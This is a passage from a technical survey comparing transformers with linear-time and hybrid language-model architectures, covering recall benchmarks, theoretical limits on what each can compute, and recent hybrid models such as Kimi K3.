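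| Find one item among similar ones, hardest version | 58.0 | 5.5 | 96.0 |
| Average of all 13 tests | 77.6 | 52.1 | 82.0 |

Mamba-2's near-perfect score on the single hidden item explains why some demonstrations overstate long-context ability. An unusual item in unrelated text is easy to identify as worth storing, whereas nothing in a phone book marks one entry as more worth storing than another.

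### Is the state too small, or badly used?

Lack of space does not seem to be the whole problem. A linear-time model that sees the question first has to remember only one number, so it should do well. Small Mamba models that Jelassi and colleagues trained on a task of this kind solved it perfectly. However, when Waleffe and colleagues put the name before the phone book, their 8-billion-parameter models improved but still fell well behind the transformer.

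Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, traced the cause of recall failures in Nvidia's Mamba-2 model and a similar model from the French company Mistral. When they wrote the word "target" before the right entry, the Nvidia model's accuracy on long phone books more than doubled. The model still had just as much to store, so it must have had trouble identifying which entry mattered.

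The difficulty comes from the step size Δ, which controls how strongly a token overwrites the state. Each layer computes Δ from its current representation of the token. For a digit in the phone book, that representation has to include whether the digit belongs to the requested person. Without the extra word, this information took nearly ten layers to build up and several more to affect Δ. By then, the digits had passed many of the layers that do most of the storing.

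Yarden and colleagues confirmed this by changing Δ for only the ten digits of the right number. Using the values from the marked phone book raised accuracy on the unmarked one to nearly that of the marked one. Increasing Δ at those digits made recall almost perfect. The state therefore had enough room for phone books of at least the lengths they tested.

Lindqvist and Orvieto reached a similar conclusion about copying. They gave their language models a passage twice in a row and measured how often each model correctly predicted the next token of the second copy. For passages of 2,048 tokens, softmax attention scored 95.4% and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet fell to about 50%, the same as its score without seeing the passage first. After further training on copying, the same model with the same state scored 99.8% at that length. Training on longer passages brought it to 98% at 16,384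 tokens and 77% at 32,768.

That training reduced the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text, with no earlier copy to rely on, from 49.4% to 22.4%. The experiment shows that a fixed-size state can support long-range copying, but this model was no longer useful as a language model.

The best update rule for language is not always the best for storage. In single layers with equal state sizes, plain linear attention copied 91% of 4,096 random tokens. Kimi Delta Attention copied only 49%, because it had learned to erase 44% of its channels almost immediately.

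### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model can learn some tasks from examples without storing them. Suppose each example pairs an input x, a list of 20 numbers, with an output y that is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The best estimate of the weights depends on two running totals, Σxxᵀ and Σxy. These totals take up 420 numbers whether there are ten examples or ten thousand, so a fixed-size state can hold everything the task requires.

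Experiments from 2024 support this. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch to infer functions from examples. Mamba did as well as a transformer on a range of these tasks, and its ability to choose what to store helped most when the function was a decision tree or a small neural network. In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) found that Mamba closely matched transformers on both simple functions and language tasks.

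*Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) proves that a simplified Mamba needs about as many in-context examples as a softmax transformer to learn functions that depend on only one direction of the input. The proof assumes that the model forgets a negligible amount, which may not be true for long prompts.

Linear-time models do worse when the task requires looking up particular examples. Park and colleagues found such limits and proposed a hybrid to overcome them. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied how models infer the rules of an invented language from sample strings. Transformers did better at this, and Jelassi and colleagues report that the advantage came from "n-gram heads", attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the last few tokens and use what came next.

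A practical example is TREC, a task in which a model sorts questions into categories after seeing labelled examples. Waleffe and colleagues measured 54% for pure Mamba-2, 68% for the transformer and 68.5% for the hybrid, all without extra training on long texts.

Their results on the multiple-choice test MMLU show a different kind of failure. After 1.1 trillion training tokens, and with five worked examples in the prompt, the transformer scored 46.3% and Mamba-2 29.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But when the researchers left the list of choices out of the prompt and compared the probability of each answer's text, the scores were 39.2% and 38.2%. Mamba-2 had learned nearly as much as the transformer, but had trouble connecting an answer in the list to its letter.

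More training largely fixed this. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the transformer scored 50.1% with five examples, Mamba-2 48.7% and the hybrid 53.6%. Developers have since trained hybrids on as many as 36 trillion tokens, so difficulty following a common format is unlikely to persist. Phone-book lookup improved much less over the same training and is the more serious problem.

Adding five examples to the prompt raised the transformer's score by 4.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the hybrid and 1.5 for Mamba-2. This is weak evidence that the transformer learned more from the prompt, because it comes from a single benchmark on which the transformer also had the lowest score without examples.

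### Training purely linear models to recall

Lindqvist and Orvieto suspected that ordinary text gives linear-time models too little practice in recall, so they changed training in two ways. They repeated sentences later in the same text, so that repetitions made up 10% of it. They also gave up to five times the usual weight to tokens that the model predicted much better with the whole context than with a short stretch of it. They kept the architecture, state size and number of training tokens the same.

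Applying both changes during the last fifth of training raised the linear models' average accuracy at extracting facts from documents by 18.5 points. Using them throughout training helped Kimi Delta Attention more.

| Model and training | Accuracy at extracting facts |
|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention, standard training | 21.0% |
| Kimi Delta Attention, both changes throughout | 48.9% |
| Softmax attention, standard training | 52.1% |
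| Softmax attention, both changes | 65.4% |

The linear model almost matched a transformer trained the standard way, but the same training changes also improved the transformer. If developers adopted them for every architecture, a gap of about 16 points would remain. Better training can make a purely linear model good enough for more uses, but it does not remove the transformer's advantage.

The changes also made Kimi Delta Attention worse at language modelling, raising its average perplexity on two tests by 1.8, or about 6%. For comparison, Olmo Hybrid's scaling fits projected an advantage of only about 4% for hybrids over transformers at 10^22 FLOP. The tests and model sizes differ, but a developer who switched to a purely linear model for its lower loss could lose much of that benefit by training it to recall.

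The models also remained unreliable at finding hidden items. Kimi Delta Attention's average success rate on texts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens rose from 37% to 54%. It reached 84% when the prompt repeated the exact words that came before the item, but users who don't know where the answer is can't usually supply those words. All these models had about 340 million parameters, and the effect of such training on large models is unknown.

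### How many attention layers are enough?

Adding attention layers works better. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The models covered six linear-time designs at several ratios of linear-time to full-attention layers. The table gives average RULER scores in percent, and the transformer scored 42.3.

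| Linear-time design | No attention | 24 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 32.0 | 41.7 | 35.2 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 35.6 | 34.1 | 35.2 | 42.5 | 43.6 |
| Gated linear attention | 14.4 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| HGRN2 | 20.3 | 30.3 | 36.8 | 43.4 | 39.5 |
| Average | 25.6 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 39.0 | 39.7 |

Over the same range of ratios, average accuracy on ordinary language tests stayed between 47.2% and 48.0%. A developer who chose the ratio by loss or by short-text benchmarks could easily include too few attention layers. Wang and colleagues recommend one attention layer for every three to six linear-time layers, using either Gated DeltaNet or HGRN2 (a linear attention design with a learned decay) for the linear-time layers. Nvidia's hybrid has a ratio of six to one, at the edge of this range.

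The individual scores are noisy. DeltaNet did better at 24 to 1 than at 12 to 1, which is hard to explain except by chance. The models also processed only 4,096 tokens at a time, and the best ratio could differ for much longer texts. The choice of linear-time layer matters, since gated linear attention never came close to the transformer's scores.

A few attention layers are enough because they do most of the retrieving. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) gave models questions that require two lookups. If a story says that the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is has to find "Alice" first and then use that name to find "garden". The researchers moved internal representations from one story into another and observed which answer the model gave.

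In hybrids with separate layers, linear-time layers carried the name forward and an attention layer used it to find the place. In Nvidia's Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of the step from name to answer, though only 4 of the 28 layers that pass information between tokens used it. In some hybrids, the linear-time layers after the last attention layer also retrieved facts from their own state, but with a smaller effect. Qiao and colleagues found a similar division in their small hybrids, where information about a hidden item entered almost entirely at the full-attention layers.

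Olmo Hybrid provides the best recent test of hybrids on longer texts. The table gives Merrill and colleagues' RULER scores after both 7-billion-parameter models were trained further on long texts. To prepare a model for texts longer than those it was first trained on, YaRN rescales the position information in the attention layers, while DroPE removes it.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
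|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (transformer), YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

At 64,000 tokens the released hybrid leads by 14.1 points, but by only 6.0 when both models use YaRN. Some of the larger lead may still come from the architecture, because DroPE should suit a hybrid, whose linear-time layers already keep track of word order. Without a DroPE version of Olmo 3, however, we can't tell how much a transformer would have gained. Olmo 3 also uses sliding windows in most of its layers, so the result does not show that a hybrid recalls more than a transformer with full attention throughout.

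### Where hybrids still fall behind

In Nvidia's comparison, the hybrid still trailed the transformer most clearly on questions that combine facts from several documents. With training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 41.9 on HotpotQA, a test of this kind, and the transformer scored 48.2. On 2WikiMQA, a similar test, the hybrid scored 29.1 and the transformer 35.5. Across nine long-text tasks, the transformer led by only 1.4 points, because the hybrid did better on several of the others.

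Waleffe and colleagues suspected that the hybrid's deficit came from its training data. They had filled long training sequences by joining unrelated texts, which may have led the state space layers to treat separate documents as connected. The hybrid was ahead, 38.5 to 35.0, on RULER's version of HotpotQA, where the irrelevant paragraphs came from a different source. Since the deficit reversed when those paragraphs changed, it probably isn't a fixed limit of the architecture.

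Small changes to prompt wording also affected the hybrid more. Its score on another multi-document test ranged from 10.6 to 16.2, while the transformer's ranged from 15.3 to 17.7. Developers had tuned the standard prompts for transformers, so part of the hybrid's deficit may come from the test prompts.

Longer chains of lookups are a greater concern. Kale and colleagues found that hybrids with separate attention layers spread the step from name to answer over about two of those layers, while models with attention in every layer spread it over three to eight. Two layers were enough for questions with two lookups. It is less clear whether they are enough for long chains, and the Chinese company MiniMax has reported weak multi-step reasoning in its large hybrid.

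## What has been proved about what each architecture can compute?

Theorists have proved limits on every architecture compared so far, but some of the proofs depend on assumptions. Counting alone shows that a fixed-size state cannot recall arbitrarily long texts. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot follow an arbitrarily long series of changes if an unproved conjecture about circuits is true. Theorists have also argued that some language tasks need quadratic computation, which would make them impossible for any linear-time model, but that argument relied on a hypothesis that was disproved in October 2026.

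### Following the cups

Theorists use "state tracking" to mean working out the state of something after a series of changes. Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Swapping cups 1 and 2, then cups 2 and 3, moves the ball to third place, but the same swaps in the opposite order leave it in second. A person can find the ball after a thousand swaps by remembering its position and updating it at each swap. "State" here means the arrangement of the cups, not a layer's memory. The same problem arises in chess, where a list of moves determines the board, and in programs that repeatedly exchange the values of variables.

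A transformer processes all the swaps in parallel, and its number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out one after another. Two classes of problem make this precise:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input. The gates can count their inputs, and the circuit's size may grow only polynomially.
- NC¹ allows only simple gates with two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

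A fixed-depth transformer can only compute functions in TC⁰ before it outputs a token. Tracking the positions of five cups as they are swapped is among the hardest problems in NC¹, because Barrington showed in 1986 how to rewrite any problem in NC¹ as a series of swaps of five objects. If a fixed-depth transformer could track the cups through any number of swaps before outputting a token, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal. The standard conjecture is that they differ, but nobody has proved it.

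Deep transformers could still do well on long inputs without contradicting the theorem. A network can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 20 rounds for a million swaps. A model with 80 layers might therefore have enough depth for a very long game.

Simple state space models have the same limit. *The Illusion of State*, a 2024 paper also led by Merrill, proved that S4 and Mamba can solve only problems in TC⁰. Each token only scales the entries of the state and adds something to them. Scaling factors, unlike swaps, give the same result in any order, so a circuit can combine them in a few parallel steps even though the recurrence looks sequential.

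### Swapping two entries of the state

The delta rule can do more, because its correction mixes entries of the state. Suppose the state is (3, 7), the key is (1, −1)/√2, the new value is zero and the write strength β is 1. The layer reads (3 − 7)/√2, about −2.83, and subtracts that number times the key. Both entries become 5, their average, so the state no longer shows which was larger. If the layer subtracts twice as much, the state becomes (7, 3), swapping the two entries.

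Grazzi and colleagues proposed this change in 2025. The ordinary rule multiplies the old state by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the modified rule uses I − 2βkkᵀ instead. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line. Along the key k, the ordinary rule's eigenvalue is 1 − β, which cannot fall below 0, while the modified rule's is 1 − 2β, which can come close to −1. A negative eigenvalue lets the state flip back and forth between two arrangements. With negative eigenvalues, Gated DeltaNet can follow the five cups through any number of swaps and still train in parallel.

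Olmo Hybrid uses negative eigenvalues. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear do not, so the state-tracking theorem does not cover them.

### A task that needs both kinds of layer

Suppose a program contains a long list of bits and five variables, each holding a position in the list, such as 36 or 23. Many lines then swap the variables' values, and the last line looks up the bit at the position the first variable now holds. Merrill and colleagues call the problem of finding this bit state-based recall, and they proved that a hybrid can solve it for any number of bits and swaps.

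The hybrid needs to switch layer types only once. Gated DeltaNet layers can track the swaps, and then an attention layer can look up the bit. The opposite order also works, with attention looking up the bits at all five positions and the linear-time layers then tracking those bits through the swaps. A purely linear-time model provably fails once the list exceeds what its state can hold. A transformer fails on long series of swaps if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which is conjectured but not proved.

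A second theorem extends the advantage to a class of problems. If the input is followed by enough blank tokens, which give the model space for extra computation, a hybrid can solve every problem in NC¹, such as deciding whether a long formula of ANDs and ORs is true. A transformer with the same blank tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰. Both theorems assume idealised attention, which divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. They show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them.

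Merrill and colleagues therefore trained small models on three tasks written as short programs. The table gives accuracy on the hardest versions, with 128 swaps, 128 bits or both. It uses words where the paper's text gives no exact figure.

| Model | State tracking | Recall | State-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | falls rapidly with length | near-perfect | falls with length |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | near-perfect | 67.6% | falls with length |
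| Gated DeltaNet, ordinary | 22.3% | 67.2% | weak |
| Hybrid, negative eigenvalues | near-perfect | perfect | near-perfect |
| Hybrid, ordinary | 36.3% | perfect | 57.0% |
| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |

The results match the theory closely, including the role of negative eigenvalues. An ordinary hybrid recalls perfectly but does little better than guessing when it has to combine recall with state tracking. The training programs contained checks that revealed the variables' values partway through. Ordinary text rarely spells out such intermediate steps, so a language model may not learn to track state even if its architecture allows it.

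### What more linear-time layers cannot replace

Hybrids keep only a few layers of full attention. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that linear-time layers cannot always make up for the missing full-attention layers. The proof uses a chain of L lookups in which each answer determines where to look next. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, so a layer that reads from left to right passes each table before it can determine which entry is needed.

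A transformer with L + 1 layers of full attention can solve a task that chains L lookups, but a hybrid with L − 1 such layers cannot, even if 2^(3L²) linear-time layers follow each of them. For a chain of two lookups, three attention layers are enough, while one attention layer followed by 4,096 linear-time layers is not. The proof covers every layer with a recurrent state, including Mamba and DeltaNet, and does not rely on any unproved conjecture.

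However, the theorem applies only to extremely long texts. It requires

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L+2))

- H is the number of attention heads and d the number of entries in each.
- p is the number of bits per entry.
- n is the length of the text in tokens.

With 32 heads of 128 entries each, at 16 bits per entry, the left side is 65,536. For the theorem to apply to two lookups, the text would need at least 2^16,384 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem therefore cannot explain the weak multi-step reasoning that MiniMax reported in its large hybrid.

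Ye and colleagues also proved a limit on sparse attention. The task is to mark each number in a list whose sum with some earlier number is a multiple of a given number. One layer of full attention can do this with a single tiny head. One layer of sparse attention that summarises and selects blocks of tokens needs a width that grows in proportion to the block size. Real models stack dozens of layers, so we can infer little about them from this result.

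These limits concern what a model computes before it outputs a token. Ye and colleagues cite proofs that, by writing out intermediate steps, a small one-layer transformer can solve their chain of lookups and transformers can simulate any polynomial-time algorithm. Linear-time models gain less from written reasoning because the steps they write still have to pass through the same fixed-size state. Wen and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, recurrent models remain weaker than transformers even when both write out their steps.

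### The argument that some tasks need quadratic time

Other results concern how much computation a task needs, whatever model performs it. Keles and colleagues (2022) and Alman and Song (2023) argued that no algorithm can compute attention in much less than quadratic time, even approximately. Alman and Song found that nearly linear time is enough when the numbers in the queries and keys stay well below √(log n), but not once they reach that order of magnitude.

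A model could avoid those bounds by not using attention. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) aim to rule this out with a task that any fast model must fail, which is to find the two least similar documents among n.

Alman and Yu describe each document by a vector with a 1 for every keyword it contains and a 0 for every other keyword. If the keywords are "rent", "boat", "tax" and "garden", a letter about rent and tax becomes (1, 0, 1, 0) and a note about a boat in a garden becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). These vectors have no 1 in the same position, so their dot product is zero, which means they are orthogonal and have the lowest possible similarity. Finding the least similar pair in a collection therefore also shows whether the collection contains an orthogonal pair.

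The obvious way to find the least similar pair among n documents is to compare every document with every other, which takes about n²/2 comparisons. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that no method can find an orthogonal pair among n vectors in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero, even when the vectors are only a constant times log n entries long. If the conjecture is true, no linear-time model can find the least similar pair in every long list of documents, regardless of its training or number of parameters. By contrast, Alman and Yu designed a transformer that detects whether a sufficiently dissimilar pair exists, using a single attention unit with a small network before and after it.

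The main evidence for the conjecture came from satisfiability, or SAT. A k-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of up to k statements about true-or-false variables to hold. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the n variables satisfies every clause, and exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ assignments. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, as k grows, no method stays substantially faster than exhaustive search.

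SAT can be connected with documents by splitting a formula's variables into two groups. With 40 variables, each group has 20 variables and 2^20 possible assignments, or about a million. Each assignment gets a vector with a 1 for every clause it leaves unsatisfied. Two assignments, one from each group, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors have no 1 in the same position. Comparing all pairs takes 2^40 steps. A method that needed only N^1.9 steps for N vectors would take 2^38, and a saving of that kind for every k would contradict the strong hypothesis.

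### The refutation of October 2026

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses, and Anthropic soon released its own. For any fixed k, the algorithms solve k-SAT in about

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, and this exponent grows more slowly than n. The strong hypothesis therefore no longer supports any bound on attention or document similarity.

The bounds may still be true. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the failure of the hypotheses does not make their implications false. The construction with two groups of variables turns a fast method for orthogonal vectors into a fast method for SAT, but it does not turn a fast method for SAT into one for orthogonal vectors.

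The refutation also has no direct practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. His calculation does not cover Anthropic's algorithm.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 can partly replace the lost ones, preserving many of the old results almost unchanged. The weaker hypothesis does not restore the results about attention. A method that found orthogonal vectors in n^1.9 steps would give a SAT algorithm that takes about 2^(0.95n) steps, and the new algorithms are already faster than that on large enough formulas.

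### Does the orthogonal vectors conjecture still stand?

The orthogonal vectors conjecture was still open in November 2026. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, writes that the new SAT algorithms are not known to give a fast enough method for orthogonal vectors to refute it. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) says that Alman and Song's proof works directly from the conjecture, so the refutation does not affect their bound. The bound for the least-similar-documents task is also unaffected, since an orthogonal pair is by definition a least similar one.

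But there is less reason to believe the conjecture than there was a year ago. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two conjectures of the same kind, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and the other about shortest paths in networks. A month later, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted a conjecture that had supported the hardness of orthogonal vectors for longer vectors. Fischer credits the result almost entirely to AI.

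In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier on why people believed the 3SUM and APSP conjectures. His main reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. Much of the remaining case for the orthogonal vectors conjecture also rests on years of failed human attempts, which are weaker evidence now that AI systems are finding such algorithms within weeks. The conjecture still has some formal support. Brunner and colleagues note that a version of the strong exponential time hypothesis for clauses of unlimited length is still open, and the construction with two groups of variables links that version to orthogonal vectors with many entries.

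Chukhin proved part of the conjecture by showing that fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates need close to n² gates to detect an orthogonal pair, at least when the vectors are somewhat longer than the conjecture assumes. The proof does not extend to neural networks, because they can also add and count, which such circuits cannot do efficiently.

Even disproving the conjecture might not matter much in practice. The new algorithm for three numbers takes about n^1.9992 steps instead of n². For a million numbers, this saves about 1%, before any overhead. A method with a similar saving for orthogonal vectors would disprove the conjecture but still take too many steps for a linear-time model.

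### What a forecaster can take from worst-case theorems

The memory limits are the safest of these results because no new algorithm can change them. But they don't reliably predict when a model will fail. Nvidia's pure Mamba-2 model made mistakes on phone books that its state had room for. The state-tracking theorem has the same weakness. Under the theorem, deep transformers can follow very long games, but the small transformers in the Olmo experiments failed within 128 swaps. Theorems like these can be used to identify which abilities are at risk, but not the length at which a trained model loses them.

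An AI agent can often hand the tasks in these proofs to a tool. An agent that needs the least similar pair among 10,000 documents can write a short program to compare the roughly 50 million pairs of vectors, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. Quadratic time is a serious obstacle only if the comparison requires a language model's judgement.

Merrill and colleagues derive a prediction about scaling from their theorems. They treat language modelling as a large collection of separate small tasks and argue that an architecture able to represent more of these tasks learns more from each token. They predict that this lowers the data constant B in the scaling law without changing the exponents, which is compatible with their scaling fits. However, negative eigenvalues, which the small models needed for state tracking, barely changed how well their 1-billion-parameter hybrids predicted text.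 The hybrid's advantage in training therefore probably comes from something else, and forecasters should estimate the size of that advantage from measured training runs.

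## How far has the shift already gone?

As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) is a hybrid, and several other Chinese and American developers have released hybrids. Purely linear-time models remain small. Two major Chinese companies, MiniMax and DeepSeek, have built leading models without linear attention, and the makers of the strongest closed models do not disclose their designs.

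### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

The largest test of a linear-time layer so far is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026. The company released the weights and a technical report eleven days later. According to its model card, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts about a million tokens of context. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, the linear-time layer, and 24 use full attention.

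codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, which summarises the technical report, explains that every fourth layer uses full attention, and so does the last one. Kimi Linear, the 48-billion-parameter model in which Moonshot AI first tried the design, had full attention in 7 of its 27 layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the company made the model 58 times larger while keeping almost the same share of full attention.

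The table gives some of the scores that Moonshot AI published for K3 and the two strongest closed models of the time.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Expert questions, no tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 74.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 |
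| Finding facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |

K3 did best on the last two tests, where poor recall would probably show. On BrowseComp, it normally condensed its context after 300,000 tokens, but it still scored 90.4 when it kept everything in its million-token window. K3 fell short on difficult science questions, which have short prompts, so the linear-time layers' limited memory is unlikely to be the cause.

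Moonshot AI acknowledges in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 57.1 on its index of general ability, against 59.9 and 58.9 for the two closed models. The next-best open-weight model scored 51.1.

K3's results show that a hybrid can come close to the best models at this scale, but there is no transformer trained in the same way to test whether the hybrid is better. Moonshot AI reports a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over its previous model, K2, but attributes this to several changes, including better training data.

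K3.1 Pro, released in the autumn, keeps all 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and replaces full attention with sparse attention in the other 24. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the phase in which a pretrained language model learns to follow instructions and complete tasks. We therefore can't infer much about the change in attention from its higher scores, except that the change did not prevent them.

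In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached K3.1 Pro's score. This lag was 64 days when the weights came out on November 4 and 93 days by December 3, since it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Closed labs may have reached the same score earlier with unreleased models.

### Other hybrids

Other major developers released hybrids before K3. Qwen, Nvidia and IBM had done so by early 2026, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. Later that year, the Chinese company Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3-Flash, which uses Moonshot AI's linear-time layer. The table shows how these models divide their layers.

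| Model | Total parameters (used per token) | Linear-time layers | Other attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | 80 billion (3 billion) | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 full |
| Ring-linear, larger version (2025) | 104 billion (6.1 billion) | 7 Lightning Attention | for every 1 full |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | 30 billion (3 billion) | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 full |
| Qwen 3.5 (2026) | 397 billion (17 billion) | 3 Gated DeltaNet | for every 1 full |
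| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 full |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) | 320 billion (18 billion) | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 sparse |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (2026) | 125 billion (6 billion) | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 sparse |

The figures for GLM-5.3-Flash come from Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, and the layer pattern of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from the website gmagazine.

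Most of these models have about three linear-time layers for each attention layer. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* found that the median share of attention layers in seven models from 2026 was a quarter, which is within the range Wang and colleagues recommended after testing recall in small models. But the seven models' agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent discoveries would be, because developers read one another's papers and sometimes reuse one another's layers.

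Some developers have also adopted the design in only some of their models. Z.ai used it in a smaller, faster model, but its 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 has no Kimi Delta Attention. This approach lets a company try a new architecture without risking its most expensive training run.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax adopted linear attention early and then abandoned it. In January 2025 it released MiniMax-01, a 456-billion-parameter hybrid with seven layers of Lightning Attention for each layer of full attention, and in June it built the reasoning model M1 on the same design. In October it released M2, which has 230 billion parameters and full attention in every layer.

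MiniMax explained that its hybrids had looked as good as transformers on the standard benchmarks of the time, both in small experiments and at full size. A weakness in complex multi-step reasoning became clear only at the larger scale. The company then developed better tests for that weakness, but could not be sure that results from small experiments would hold for large models or that the hybrids had no other hidden weaknesses.

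MiniMax also had practical objections to linear attention. It was more sensitive to rounding errors than full attention. The software for reusing stored prompts was immature, and it was unclear how to combine linear attention with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but without good software the company could not get that saving in practice.

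This is the best-documented failure of a large hybrid, and it is strongest as evidence against designs like MiniMax's. MiniMax-01's Lightning Attention lacks the delta rule that Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet use, and the model has less than half K3's share of full-attention layers. K3's results make a general flaw in hybrids less likely, but MiniMax's warning about benchmarks still applies. A developer that checks a new hybrid only on familiar tests may miss abilities it has lost.

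### DeepSeek and Subquadratic

DeepSeek has shown that long contexts can require far fewer computing resources without any recurrent layers. Its largest V4 model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs a much smaller cache than a three-to-one hybrid with ordinary attention would.

Sparse attention is also spreading into hybrids. K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next all use linear-time layers for most of the network and sparse attention for the rest. Developers can therefore adopt DeepSeek's method without giving up linear attention, and full attention may disappear even from models that keep a KV cache.

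The American start-up Subquadratic makes the boldest claims for sparse attention. In *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026), the company says that its attention needs 64.5 times less computation than full attention at a million tokens, and that this computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. The saving applies only to attention. In the 70-billion-parameter example model, it would reduce the total computation for a million-token text about ninefold, because the work of applying the weights would remain.

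Subquadratic reports that SubQ found a single hidden fact in every trial with texts of one and two million tokens, and in 98% of trials at six and twelve million. This is limited evidence of long-context ability, since even Nvidia's pure Mamba-2 model nearly always passed this kind of test, though on much shorter texts. SubQ's 99.1% on RULER, which includes harder tests, is better evidence, but Subquadratic gives that result for 128,000 tokens, about a hundredth of the longest context it advertises. On graduate-level science questions, SubQ scored 85.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92%.

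The company says that Appen, a firm that supplies and evaluates AI training data, independently verified these scores. Such a check can confirm that the model achieved the scores, but it can't show that the model can reason over twelve million tokens.

On December 2, Subquadratic released a second model, Savant, which accepts four million tokens. *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* (Dotson, 2026) reports that chief executive Alex Whedon wanted customers to get used to that length before the company offered more. Whedon also said that the businesses Subquadratic works with usually limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. If that habit persists, many customers will gain little from a longer context.

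### Software, caching and precision

A hybrid saves money only if the software that runs it is efficient. Operations on a chip are carried out by small programs called kernels. Developers have spent years tuning kernels for softmax attention, but they have to write new ones for each kind of linear-time layer. FlashKDA, Moonshot AI's kernel for Kimi Delta Attention, uses the chunkwise method with chunks of 16 tokens. Most of the work is then matrix multiplication, which an Nvidia H100 can do about 15 times as fast as ordinary arithmetic.

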